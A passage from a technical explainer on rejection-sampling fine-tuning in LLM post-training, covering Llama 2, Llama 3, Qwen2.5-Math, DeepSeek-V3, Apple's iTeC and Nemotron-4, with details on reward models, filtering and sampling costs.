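For the SFT stage, annotators wrote both the prompts and the ideal answers. Meta stopped collecting these after 27,540 examples. Touvron and colleagues had checked 180 of them against answers sampled from the SFT model and found that the model's were often about as good, so they decided to put more of the annotation effort into comparing model answers. An annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, picked the better one and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better".

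Thomas Scialom, who helped lead the project, explained the reasoning in an interview for Super Data Science's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023). Comparing two answers takes much less time than writing one, so Meta could collect far more comparisons. He also thought comparisons could help a model outperform its annotators. A model that imitates a good writer also learns the writer's mistakes, but if it answers ten times, some of the answers will match the writer's best work. Training that favours those answers shifts the model's whole output towards them. Scialom was describing RLHF in general, but the argument fits rejection sampling especially well.

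Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, about eight and a half times as many comparisons as in the public Anthropic dataset that Dong and colleagues used for RAFT. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. The first seven batches supplied only 20% of the total, so the reward models behind the early versions probably had much less data than those behind the later versions. Meta does not say which batches it used for each version.

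Meta gathered new comparisons of the latest model's answers before training the next version, because a reward model becomes less accurate when the answers it scores no longer resemble the ones it was trained on.

### Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two qualities can conflict. In one example from Touvron and colleagues, an explanation of how a Ponzi scheme works scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. In another, a refusal to help someone cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

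Both models started from chat checkpoints. Meta added a margin $m$ to the usual training loss for a comparison, which became

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m),$$

where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The margin $m$ is larger when the annotator expressed a stronger preference, which pushes the model to separate those two scores further. The margin helped only slightly. In one test it raised the helpfulness model's accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%.

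The final helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of held-out helpfulness comparisons, and the safety model agreed on 64.5% of the safety ones, where guessing would get 50%. The helpfulness model's agreement rose to 80.7% when annotators had found one answer significantly better, and fell to 54.7% when they had seen almost no difference. Errors on nearly equal answers do little harm in rejection sampling, because the chosen answer is almost as good as the other. But the top-scored answer out of a large sample may be only one of several equally good ones.

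### From V1 to V5

The full cycle for a new version went roughly as follows:

1. Annotators compared answers from the latest models, and Meta retrained the reward models on the enlarged dataset.
2. The most recent 70B model generated $K$ answers to each prompt.
3. The best reward model available at the time scored them, and Meta kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.
4. Meta fine-tuned on the selected answers in much the same way as in SFT.

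A reader who had corresponded with the Llama 2 authors wrote in a comment on the Ahead of AI newsletter article *LLM Training* that Meta generated the answers to all the prompts before it ranked any answers or did any fine-tuning. Sampling therefore didn't alternate with training within a version the way it did in RAFT's rounds of 2,048 prompts.

Touvron and colleagues do not give the value of $K$, the number of prompts or the settings for the fine-tuning step. The closest published settings are from their SFT recipe, which used two epochs, a batch size of 64 and an initial learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

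The versions differed in where the selected answers came from and in whether PPO followed:

| Version | Source of the selected answers | Training |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Presumably the SFT model | Rejection sampling |
| V2 | V1 | Rejection sampling |
| V3 | V2 | Rejection sampling |
| V4 | Best samples from all earlier iterations | Rejection sampling |
| V5 | Best samples from all earlier iterations | Rejection sampling, then PPO |

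Touvron and colleagues restarted each version from what they call the base model, but they don't specify whether this is the pretrained model or the SFT checkpoint. STaR and ReST-EM also restarted in every round, from the pretrained model.

Only the 70B model generated answers for selection. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the same selected answers, so this stage also distilled the 70B model into them.

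The sampling temperature also needed adjusting from one version to the next. Touvron and colleagues drew up to 100 answers per prompt at different temperatures and recorded the highest reward among them. For an RLHF model, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when they drew 10 to 100 answers. That is above the 0.7 to 1.0 that Lambert reports as typical, probably because training on selected answers concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers, and a higher temperature spreads it out again.

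The effect of temperature depended on the prompt. In a separate test, Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. After RLHF, raising the temperature still produced varied poems, but the model increasingly gave the same answer to a factual question even at higher temperatures. Extra samples therefore offer more choice for creative prompts than for factual ones.

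### The regression in V3 and its repair

Through V3, Meta selected answers for each version only from the previous version's samples. The models kept improving overall, but some abilities got worse. Touvron and colleagues give only one example, which is that V3 had more trouble than earlier versions writing rhyming poems. They noticed this by reading the model's output and report no score for it.

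From V4 onwards, Meta added the best samples from all earlier iterations, including those used for V1 and V2. Touvron and colleagues say this improved performance considerably and fixed the problems they had seen, but they acknowledge that they give no figures.

Touvron and colleagues describe the regression as forgetting, a general problem in repeated training. The restarts suggest a more specific explanation. If every version begins from the same base model, it can inherit skills from the previous version only through the selected answers. Suppose V2 rhymed slightly worse than V1. Its best poems would be slightly worse too, and V3 would learn from those poems without seeing V1's. The loss could continue from version to version if the reward model gave little weight to rhyme. Putting V1's best poems back into the training data would stop the loss. This explanation fits what Meta did, but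 they did not test it.

The older samples may not fully explain the recovery either. During this period, Meta was also collecting more comparisons and prompts and retraining the reward models. After V3, it introduced Ghost Attention, a fine-tuning method that helps the model keep following an instruction over many conversation turns. A clean test would train V4 twice, once with the older samples and once without, and compare the poems.

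### Breadth, depth and the PPO stage

Touvron and colleagues compare rejection sampling and PPO by breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has more breadth because it generates $K$ answers to a prompt, whereas PPO generates only one. PPO has more depth because it updates the policy throughout training and draws each new sample from the updated policy. Rejection sampling draws all the samples for a model version from a fixed policy before fine-tuning starts.

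Repeating the process narrows the difference in depth between rejection sampling and PPO, because V3 learns from samples that V2 could produce only after its own training. As Touvron and colleagues acknowledge, a sequence of versions is therefore a slow form of PPO's feedback loop.

Rejection sampling updates the policy that generates its answers much less often than PPO does. Llama 2's PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations, each with a batch of 512 answers split into minibatches of 64, with one gradient step per minibatch, so the policy generated new answers after every eight gradient steps. Over the whole run it produced about 100,000 to 200,000 answers and learned from all of them, good and bad. With the same number of samples, rejection sampling with $K = 10$ would leave 10,000 to 20,000 answers to train on, all from the starting policy.

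The slower loop let Meta retrain the reward models between versions. During a PPO run, the reward model stays fixed while the policy drifts away from the answers that the reward model learned to judge. PPO therefore needs the KL penalty to limit this drift. Meta set the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and to 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models.

The reward in PPO combines the scores of the two reward models. If $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, the combined score is

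$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Meta then rescaled this score to make training more stable and to balance it against the KL penalty. Under the rule, the Ponzi scheme explanation would get 0.98 for an untagged prompt, since its safety score of 0.21 is above the threshold. If Meta had tagged the prompt as a safety risk, the same explanation would get 0.21. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers, so the rule relied heavily on the tags. Touvron and colleagues give this rule for PPO and don't say whether Meta also used it to choose answers in rejection sampling.

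A PPO iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70B model, so a full run lasted between 18 and 37 hours, which is short compared with months of annotation. Splitting the model's weights across many GPUs for training made generation about twenty times slower. Meta fixed this by gathering the weights on each node before generating and freeing the memory afterwards. Meta later replaced PPO in Llama 3.

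### How much each stage contributed

Touvron and colleagues illustrate the benefit of rejection sampling by drawing up to 100 answers to each training prompt and plotting the maximum and median reward. The maximum keeps rising as the number of answers grows, while the median stays flat. They describe the gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer.

The word "potential" is accurate because the plot shows what best-of-n sampling would achieve on the training prompts and includes no fine-tuned model. A model trained on the selected samples may fall well short of that, as the RAFT models did.

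The maximum score also overstates how good the winning answer is, because the same reward model both picks the winner and scores it. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions with the same spread. The best of 100 answers will then score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average on the reward model's scale. On average, half of that lead reflects better quality, and the other half is error that happened to favour the winner. The actual proportions for Llama 2's reward models are unknown, but the error was probably substantial, since their accuracies were about 64%.

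More direct evidence comes from a chart of win rates against ChatGPT for successive SFT and RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat, measured on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts. One panel uses Meta's reward models as the judge, and the other uses GPT-4, with the order of the two answers swapped at random.

Judged by Meta's reward models, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety after V3, before Meta had used any PPO. This is the report's best evidence for how far rejection sampling alone could take a production model, although the judges were the same kind of model that had chosen the training answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the results were less favourable overall, but the latest version still had a win rate above 60%.

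The chart shows V5 both before and after PPO, and Ahead of AI concludes from this comparison that the version with PPO is better. Touvron and colleagues do not give either version's win rate in the text, so there is no published figure for the size of the improvement. The comparison is still the closest the Llama 2 paper comes to testing a single stage, because PPO started from the rejection-sampled V5 checkpoint.

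The reward-model panel needs particular caution because PPO trains directly to raise the reward models' scores, so those scores would probably improve even if people saw no difference. The GPT-4 panel avoids this problem, but with 584 helpfulness prompts, a win rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so a small gain from PPO would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Even a clear gain would show only that PPO helped a model already trained with rejection sampling, not which method works better from the same starting point. Ahead of AI notes that a model trained with PPO and no rejection sampling would be an interesting comparison. Another useful control would be a V5 given more rejection sampling instead of PPO, since the PPO version also had more training.

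The improvement from V1 to V4 is even harder to interpret because Meta was also changing the reward models, the prompts and the pool of samples. Within each iteration, it trained several candidates and used the latest reward models to choose between them, which added another round of selection. So the chart cannot show that rejection sampling was responsible for most of the improvement, even though it was the only RLHF algorithm Meta used for those versions.

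In a more controlled experiment on the data, Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six models, adding between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. The average safety score rose as they added safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. The models also wrongly refused more requests, but even with all the safety data, this happened on only about 0.05% of the helpfulness test set. Wrong refusals were much more common on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of training examples mattered, but it doesn't compare training algorithms.

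The published human evaluation covers only the final models. On roughly 4,000 prompts, raters preferred the 70B model to ChatGPT 36% of the time, preferred ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, the 70B model's win rate was about 53%, compared with over 60% on a different set of prompts when GPT-4 was the judge. When Meta removed the system prompt it had given ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate in the human evaluation rose from 36% to 44%. Since changing the opponent's instructions alone shifted the result by eight points, it is risky to read much into small differences between versions.

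For the smaller models, even the V5 comparison could not distinguish the effects of selection and distillation from the 70B model. Touvron and colleagues left analysis of the distillation effect for future work.

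## Llama 3 in 2024: rejection sampling as the source of fine-tuning data

With Llama 3, Meta kept rejection sampling and eventually dropped PPO. Meta released the first two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in April 2024 and described their post-training as a combination of SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO (Meta, 2024). In July, it released Llama 3.1, which added a model with 405 billion parameters and updated the two smaller ones. The accompanying technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a pipeline of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO. Meta chose this relatively simple procedure because more complex RL algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale.

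Rejection sampling supplied much of the SFT data for Llama 3, whereas in Llama 2 it was the main RLHF algorithm and came after an SFT stage built on human-written answers.

### One of the six rounds

Meta ran six rounds of post-training, each roughly as follows:

1. Annotators talk to several models that Meta has trained on different data mixes. For each prompt they compare answers from two of the models and rate how much better the preferred one is. They can then edit it, or tell the model how to improve it, so some prompts end up with three ranked answers.
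2. Meta trains a reward model, starting from the pretrained checkpoint, on all the preference data collected so far. It leaves out pairs whose answers the annotators found similar.
3. For each prompt from the annotation work, the best earlier chat model generates K answers, typically 10 to 30, and the reward model picks one.
4. Meta combines the chosen answers with other synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data, then fine-tunes the pretrained model on the mixture. For the largest models this took 8,500 to 9,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.
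5. Meta trains the resulting model with DPO, mainly on the most recent comparisons.

At the reward-model, SFT and DPO stages, Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings.

The sampler in step 3 was usually the best checkpoint from the previous round, but it could be the best checkpoint for a particular skill. The reward model had been trained on human comparisons for these prompts, which probably made its choices more reliable than on new prompts.

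DPO supplies something that fine-tuning on selected answers lacks, which is a penalty on bad answers. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, its standard loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the checkpoint it started from. Meta set $\beta$ to 0.1. Only the difference between the two terms matters, so the loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. To prevent this, Meta added the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer with a weight of 0.2. It also excluded the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a message. These appear in both answers, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once,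 and Meta suspected that this made the model repeat itself or stop abruptly.

### What went into the fine-tuning mix

Meta announced in July that synthetic data made up the vast majority of Llama 3's SFT examples. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for Llama 2 and Llama 3, told Latent Space that Llama 3's post-training had basically no human-written answers. That is a slight exaggeration, because people edited some of the answers, and linguists and native speakers wrote 2.4% of the multilingual data.

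The share of the synthetic data that came from rejection sampling is harder to determine, because the published breakdown of the SFT mix is by subject, with 53% general English, 21% reasoning and tools, 15% code and smaller shares for the rest. Only the multilingual part is broken down by source, and 18.8% of it was rejection-sampled answers. Multilingual examples were 3% of the whole mix, so the rejection-sampled multilingual answers made up about 0.6% of it, assuming both percentages count examples.

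Meta cleaned and filtered the reward model's top choices before training on them. Data from early rounds had too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies, so Meta wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. It then tested the quality of each example in two ways. An example passed the first test if its reward model score was in the top quarter, and the second if a Llama 3 checkpoint gave it full marks on features such as accuracy and tone. The two scores often disagreed, and Meta kept examples that passed either test because this found the most good examples in an internal test set.

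The top-quarter rule ranks examples by reward across different prompts. Rewards are not strictly comparable between prompts, so an example could miss the top quarter because of its prompt rather than its answer. Also accepting examples on the second score would have kept some of these.

Finally, Meta removed near-duplicates. It grouped similar conversations and sorted each group by quality multiplied by difficulty. It then went down each sorted list, keeping a conversation only if it was not too similar to those already kept.

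### Making thirty answers affordable

Drawing 10 to 30 answers per prompt from a very large model takes a lot of computation, and GPU memory limits the speed. While writing an answer, a model stores two vectors (a key and a value) for each earlier token in every layer to avoid recomputing them. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, calculated that this key-value cache takes 800 KB per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, or up to 1.6 GB for a sequence of 2,048 tokens. GPUs are most efficient when generating many answers at once, because each step reads the model's weights from memory and a bigger batch uses that one read for more answers. Throughput therefore depends on how many caches fit in memory.

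Earlier systems reserved one continuous stretch of memory for each answer, often long enough for the longest answer allowed. In tests of these systems, Kwon and colleagues found that only 20% to 38% of the cache memory held tokens. PagedAttention divides the cache into small blocks, of 16 tokens by default, and assigns them as the answer grows, so each answer wastes less than one block. A table records where each block is, which allows the blocks to be anywhere in memory.

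The tables also let all the answers to a prompt share the blocks that hold the prompt's tokens, since each answer's table can point to the same blocks. Before the system writes an answer's tokens into a shared block, usually the partly filled one at the end of the prompt, it copies that block.

With a prompt of $P$ tokens and $n$ answers of $A$ tokens each, separate caches hold $n(P + A)$ tokens, while a shared cache holds $P + nA$. Sharing saves a lot of memory when prompts are long compared with answers. Kwon and colleagues measured savings of 6% to 10% on a dataset of short instructions and 16% to 31% on real ChatGPT conversations.

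The saving for Llama 3 may have been larger. General English examples in its SFT mix averaged 657 tokens of context and 317 tokens in the final answer. At those lengths, ten answers to one prompt would need space for 9,740 tokens if each kept its own copy of the context and 3,827 if they shared one copy, a saving of 61%. This assumes that all ten answers are in memory together and the rejection-sampled prompts were about as long as the others.

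If the system assigns memory on demand, many answers can grow at once and use it all up. The system then has to move some caches to the CPU's memory and bring them back later, which is slow. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta avoided this by setting a maximum answer length and starting a request only when there was enough memory for an answer that long. The paper reports that PagedAttention, used this way, more than doubled throughput during rejection sampling, but it does not separate the effect of sharing prompts from that of wasting less memory.

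The main benefit was probably lower cost rather than better answers. Doubling the number of samples from 15 to 30 raises best-of-n's maximum win rate against a single draw only from 94% to 97%.

### Different checks for different subjects

General English made up 82% of the human comparisons, code 7%, and reasoning and tools together 6%. The reward model therefore had much less human data on technical subjects, where correctness checks are also easier to build. Meta varied how it sampled and selected responses by subject.

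For code, Meta trained a specialist model. It branched off from the main pretraining run, continued on a trillion tokens that were more than 85% code, and then went through similar post-training with mostly code data. This specialist generated the candidate answers to coding prompts, so the general model was trained partly on the output of a model with more training on code.

Meta also used system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) to steer the style of the candidates. In one example, the model wrote a function that counts the ways to climb a staircase. Without the system prompt, its code stored every intermediate result in an array, while with the prompt it kept only the last two and included comments and clearer variable names. A model fine-tuned on such answers, with the system prompt removed, would learn to write this way by default.

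For multilingual prompts, Meta picked sampling temperatures at random between 0.2 and 1 in early rounds to get varied answers. High temperatures gave more creative answers but also made the model switch languages unnaturally mid-answer. In the last round, Meta settled on 0.6, about half the best temperature for Llama 2's RLHF model, which shows how much the best setting depends on the task and the measure. Before the reward model chose an answer, Meta also checked that the answer's language and script matched the prompt's. For example, a Hindi question written in Latin letters should not get an answer in Devanagari script.

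For mathematics, Llama 3 generated a varying number of step-by-step solutions per problem. Meta first discarded those with a wrong final answer, then used Llama 3 to judge whether the remaining solutions were valid. Because a correct answer can follow from faulty steps, Meta trained two more kinds of reward model, one that scores a solution as a whole and one that scores it step by step.

For harder problems, Meta combined the stepwise reward model with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a solution one step at a time, scores the partial solutions and spends more attempts on the promising ones. If the scores are accurate, the search can abandon a bad solution early, whereas independent sampling generates every solution in full.

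Meta also experimented with a version of Llama 3 that could read images. Many image questions came with a final answer but no explanation, so Meta sampled several explanations and kept those that reached the known answer. The kept explanations were wrong more often on questions the model seldom answered correctly, so Meta dropped questions whose success rate was below a threshold.

Lucky guesses make up a larger share of correct answers on harder questions. Suppose a question has four options and the model guesses whenever it cannot work out the answer. If it can solve the question 80% of the time, about 6% of its correct answers are lucky guesses, compared with about 83% if it can solve it only 5% of the time. The threshold removes many faulty explanations, but it also removes the hardest questions.

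After these checks, the reward model selected the best few explanations for each question. Meta could use the others as rejected answers in DPO.

### A strict filter that removed the hard prompts

Removing hard prompts caused a measurable problem with code. Some of the rejection-sampled answers contained bugs, and Meta could not simply run the code to find them because the answers mixed code with prose, and some users had asked for pseudocode or a small edit to a larger program.

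Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 as judges. A judge could give each answer one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only answers that earned both. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that benchmark results got worse, mainly because this filter removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts.

Filtering can change the mix of prompts substantially. Suppose half the prompts are hard, and the judge passes 90% of the answers to easy prompts but only 30% of those to hard ones. After filtering, hard prompts make up a quarter of the data. Choosing the best of $K$ answers for each prompt preserves the mix because every prompt keeps one answer, but with the additional pass mark, a prompt could lose all its answers.

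Meta kept the same pass mark and revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. It reports that this balance of quality and difficulty produced the best benchmark results, but it gives no scores for the decline or the recovery.

Revising until an answer passes also weakens the filter. If a judge passes 10% of flawed answers and its mistakes are independent, an answer that stays flawed has a 52% chance of passing within seven attempts. Meta's result suggests that keeping the hard prompts was worth some additional errors.

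### Why the largest model could not teach itself

The 8B and 70B models improved significantly when trained on synthetic code written by a larger model. In Meta's first experiments, however, training the 405B model on its own generated code did not help and sometimes made it worse.

The smaller models' gains came from distillation, but the 405B model had no stronger Llama to learn from. Yuan and colleagues' 33B model also gained nothing from its own solutions. It did improve when trained on other models' solutions, but Meta does not describe testing this with the 405B model. Another Meta experiment suggests that the largest model had less to gain from more examples. Adding the GSM8K and MATH training sets at the end of pretraining raised the 8B model's validation results by 24.0% and 6.4%, respectively, but made almost no difference to the 405B model.

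Meta's solution was to bring in information from outside the model by running the code. It produced about a million coding conversations in this way:

1. Llama 3 writes programming problems inspired by random snippets of code, which keeps the problems varied.
2. It solves each problem in a given language, with general rules of good programming in its prompt and an explanation of its thinking in the comments.
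3. A parser and a linter (a program that looks for likely mistakes without running the code) check the solution.
4. Llama 3 writes tests, and Meta runs them together with the solution.
5. If anything fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again. Only conversations that eventually pass every check go into the training data.

About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. Some of these may still have been wrong, because the model wrote its own tests and could change either the code or the tests after a failure. A mistaken solution could pass a test with the same mistake. The tests are still stronger evidence than the model's judgment alone, because a program that crashes cannot pass them.

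Meta says execution feedback fixed the failed self-training, but gives no scores for the 405B model with and without it. It also doesn't say how much filtering the first experiments used. Those experiments are therefore weak evidence against rejection-sampling fine-tuning itself, and better evidence that a strong model needs a scorer that can catch its mistakes. Filtering also accounted for most of the gain from a single batch of samples in Gulcehre and colleagues' translation experiment.

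Running code does not help much in judging documentation or explanations. For these, Meta had Llama 3 describe existing code and then reconstruct it from the description alone. Llama 3 scored each reconstruction against the original, and Meta kept the highest-scoring examples. This method produced about 1.2 million of the more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples.

### What Meta compared

For the stage after rejection sampling in Llama 3, Meta tried on-policy methods such as PPO and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no scores, compute figures or PPO settings for this comparison, so a reader cannot tell how well Meta had tuned PPO. The comparison is also between two ways of using preferences, so it does not show how rejection sampling compares with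 full RL.

Three months earlier, in April, Meta had credited PPO and DPO together with greatly improving reasoning and coding. It explained that a model struggling with a question sometimes produces the right reasoning but fails to select it, and that training on preferences teaches it to. The same observation also supports rejection sampling, which finds the occasional good answer and trains the model on it. Because Meta credited the two algorithms jointly, we cannot tell from the statement what was lost or gained by dropping PPO.

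Convenience mattered as well. In Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training*, Lambert quotes a member of the Llama 3 post-training team who said, without giving figures, that the loop of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO "performed best empirically". The team member added that the loop was reproducible and let groups working on code, mathematics and other skills work separately and feed their data into it. Selected answers are easy to combine this way because they are just text. Lambert thought that DPO is easier to scale but online RL has a higher ceiling, and Meta later moved towards online RL.

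Meta did not use rejection sampling for tool-use data, which teaches the model to call a search engine, a Python interpreter or a mathematics service, because it had seen no gains on its tool benchmarks. It gives no figures here either, but this reason implies that Meta had tried rejection sampling on the data.

The way Meta collected tool-use data may explain the result. For each message, annotators compared two options from the model and, if both had major problems, edited one. The better or corrected message then became part of the conversation. People had therefore already done much of the selecting, and the reward model had relatively few comparisons to learn from to improve on their choices. Although Meta did not draw many answers and rank them for tool use, it still used an automatic check to remove about 30% of its simplest synthetic tool-use examples, because the tool calls would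 not run or the formatting was wrong.

Meta describes no comparable trial for the general English data, where rejection sampling followed its standard form. A useful trial would apply the random-selection control from Lambert's companion code and compare the two models before and after DPO, because DPO might reduce the difference between them. *Tulu 3* (2024), from an open post-training project outside Meta, reports that rejection sampling brought minimal gains for the compute it required.

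## Other developers' pipelines in 2024

By the end of 2024, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Apple had described models that they fine-tuned on selected samples, and all three also used full RL. NVIDIA used looser filtering, and Google DeepMind trained several Gemma models with an online algorithm that imitates best-of-n sampling. These cases don't show how common the method was across the industry because, as *Tulu 3* points out, most developers of successful models publish little about their data or recipes.

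### One reward model for selection and for GRPO

In September 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen2.5-Math, a set of mathematics models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2024) describes a cycle in which a reward model helps choose the fine-tuning data, and the fine-tuned model then generates samples for training a better reward model. After the last SFT stage, the team used the final reward model in GRPO.

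The team had 580,000 English and 500,000 Chinese problems for training the model to reason in words. One round went as follows:

1. The best current model writes several solutions to each problem, which join a growing pool of candidates.
2. For a problem with a known answer, the team keeps the top $k$ solutions that reach it.
3. A synthetic problem may have no known answer, so a weighted majority vote among the solutions picks the most plausible one. The team then keeps the $k$ solutions with the highest reward from those that reach it.

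Yang and colleagues don't give $k$, but the final set had 2 million English solutions, about 3.4 per problem, and 500,000 Chinese solutions, about 1 per problem.

Voting lets developers use problems that have no answer key, but it can fail when a model repeats the same mistake across many solutions. If 30% of the solutions are correct and the wrong ones all disagree, a simple vote selects the right answer. But if 30% are correct and 40% share one wrong answer, the vote selects the wrong answer and every correct solution is discarded. Weighting the votes may prevent some of these failures.

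The team also trained the models to solve problems by running Python. For problems with known answers, it sampled solutions at several temperatures, removed duplicates after each round and drew more solutions to hard problems, which Tong and colleagues had found helpful.

The reward model gives a continuous score, but the team trained it on correctness instead of human preferences. They sampled six solutions to each of 618,000 problems, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and dropped problems where all six were right or all six were wrong.

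For GRPO, the team sampled eight answers to each problem and kept the problem only if between two and five were correct, which left 66,000 problems. If draws are independent, the prompt in the earlier example with a success rate of 0.9 would pass this test about 4% of the time, the one with 0.2 about 50%, and the one with 0.02 about 1%. GRPO therefore concentrated on problems of medium difficulty, whereas fine-tuning on every correct answer is weighted towards the easiest ones.

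The reward in GRPO was

$$r = \sigma(0.5\, r_m) + (r_v - 1),$$

where $r_m$ is the reward model's score and $r_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Correct answers always score above 0 and wrong ones below it, so the reward model only affects the ranking within each group.

Yang and colleagues don't report the models' scores after SFT and before GRPO, so the contribution of each stage is unknown. The 7B model scored 83.6% on MATH, compared with 75.1% for its predecessor, but the team had also changed the base model and enlarged the pretraining corpus from 700 billion tokens to over a trillion.

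A test of the finished models does show how useful the reward model was for selecting answers. When it picked the best of eight answers from the 7B model, the MATH score was 88.5%, compared with 87.1% for a majority vote. A single answer scored about five points lower than best-of-8. The reward model was less reliable on MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice science and mathematics test, where its picks from the 72B model's answers scored 80.1%, compared with 80.8% for a single answer and 84.9% for a majority vote.

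### Samples from models that had already been through RL

The Qwen team added another round of sampling from Qwen2-Math-Instruct, the previous generation, which it had already trained with GRPO. SFT on these samples could therefore pass on some effects of the earlier RL, as with Tong and colleagues' teacher model.

DeepSeek made this kind of transfer a central part of its pipeline. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes specialist models, trained with SFT and RL, that generated candidate answers. DeepSeek used rejection sampling to select from these candidates for the final model's SFT data, which totaled 1.5 million examples. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, the specialists came from internal versions of DeepSeek-R1 and supplied the reasoning data, while an older general model, DeepSeek-V2.5, supplied the rest. DeepSeek then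 trained the final model with RL, and later reused some of the non-reasoning data for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

In this arrangement, rejection sampling complements full RL. RL improves each specialist in its own field, and fine-tuning on selected answers then combines their skills in one model. Any gain over training on an ordinary SFT set could come from the specialists' RL, from distillation or from the selection.

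Apple took its samples from an even wider range of models. In July 2024, Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024) described two language models, one with about 3 billion parameters that runs on Apple devices and a larger one that runs on servers. They call their procedure the iterative teaching committee, or iTeC. As *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* explains it, the committee consists of the most promising recent models from SFT, rejection sampling, DPO and its variant IPO, and online RL, together with the best models from earlier rounds. One cycle has four steps:

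1. Annotators compare pairs of answers from the committee.
2. Apple updates the reward model with the new comparisons.
3. Apple trains a new set of models with the different algorithms, and the best of them join the next committee.
4. For rejection sampling, every committee member writes several answers to each prompt, and the latest reward model picks the best one overall.

Apple chose a committee member separately for each prompt instead of using the best one as the only teacher, so a model that was weaker on average could still supply the answers it was best at. Like Meta, Apple also trained the reward model on comparisons of the kind of answers it had to rank.

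The selected answers mattered most for the small model. Apple found that improving data quality was more important for larger models, while smaller ones improved greatly with more prompts. It trained the final on-device model on more than a million answers from the committee. A lot of that model's improvement therefore came from distillation, as it did for Meta's smaller Llama 2 models.

Apple also selected code by running it. A model wrote interview-style questions on 71 programming topics, with tests and several solutions for each question. Apple kept the solution to each question that passed the most tests, then filtered these down to 12,000 examples for SFT. Llama 3's pipeline also used tests written by the model itself.

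Apple's online RL algorithm, called MDLOO, also samples several answers to each prompt, but it learns from all of them. It compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

The four answers to prompt 3 in the earlier table have rewards of 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Rejection sampling would train only on the first. MDLOO would give the four answers advantages of 0.43, −0.37, −0.23 and 0.17 (before any KL penalty), making the first and last more likely and the other two less likely. MDLOO also uses a KL term to limit how far the policy moves in each iteration. Apple found MDLOO more effective than PPO in its own setting.

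### Filtering without a choice of answers

NVIDIA released Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024 and generated over 98% of its post-training data synthetically. For SFT, a model wrote three-turn dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant. According to *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the model used greedy decoding, and NVIDIA discarded dialogues whose reward fell below a threshold.

NVIDIA scored the generated text and fine-tuned on what passed, but it didn't generate several answers to each prompt and choose among them, so its method falls just outside the usual definition of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. STaR also generated only one greedy answer per question, although it retried the questions it got wrong with a hint.

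A threshold, like Meta's strict code filter, can change the mix of prompts. NVIDIA found that answers to real users' prompts got lower helpfulness scores on average than answers to its synthetic single-turn prompts, and it attributed the gap to the real prompts being harder. A fixed threshold would therefore tend to discard more of the real prompts, though NVIDIA doesn't report whether this happened.

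NVIDIA also repeated its data generation, but used a newer base model each time. Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct generated the first batch of data, which NVIDIA used to train an early checkpoint of the 340B model. The resulting chat model generated the second batch, which NVIDIA used to train a later checkpoint. Because pretraining was still going on, each new chat model had a better base as well as better data. In STaR and ReST-EM, by contrast, the base model stayed the same.

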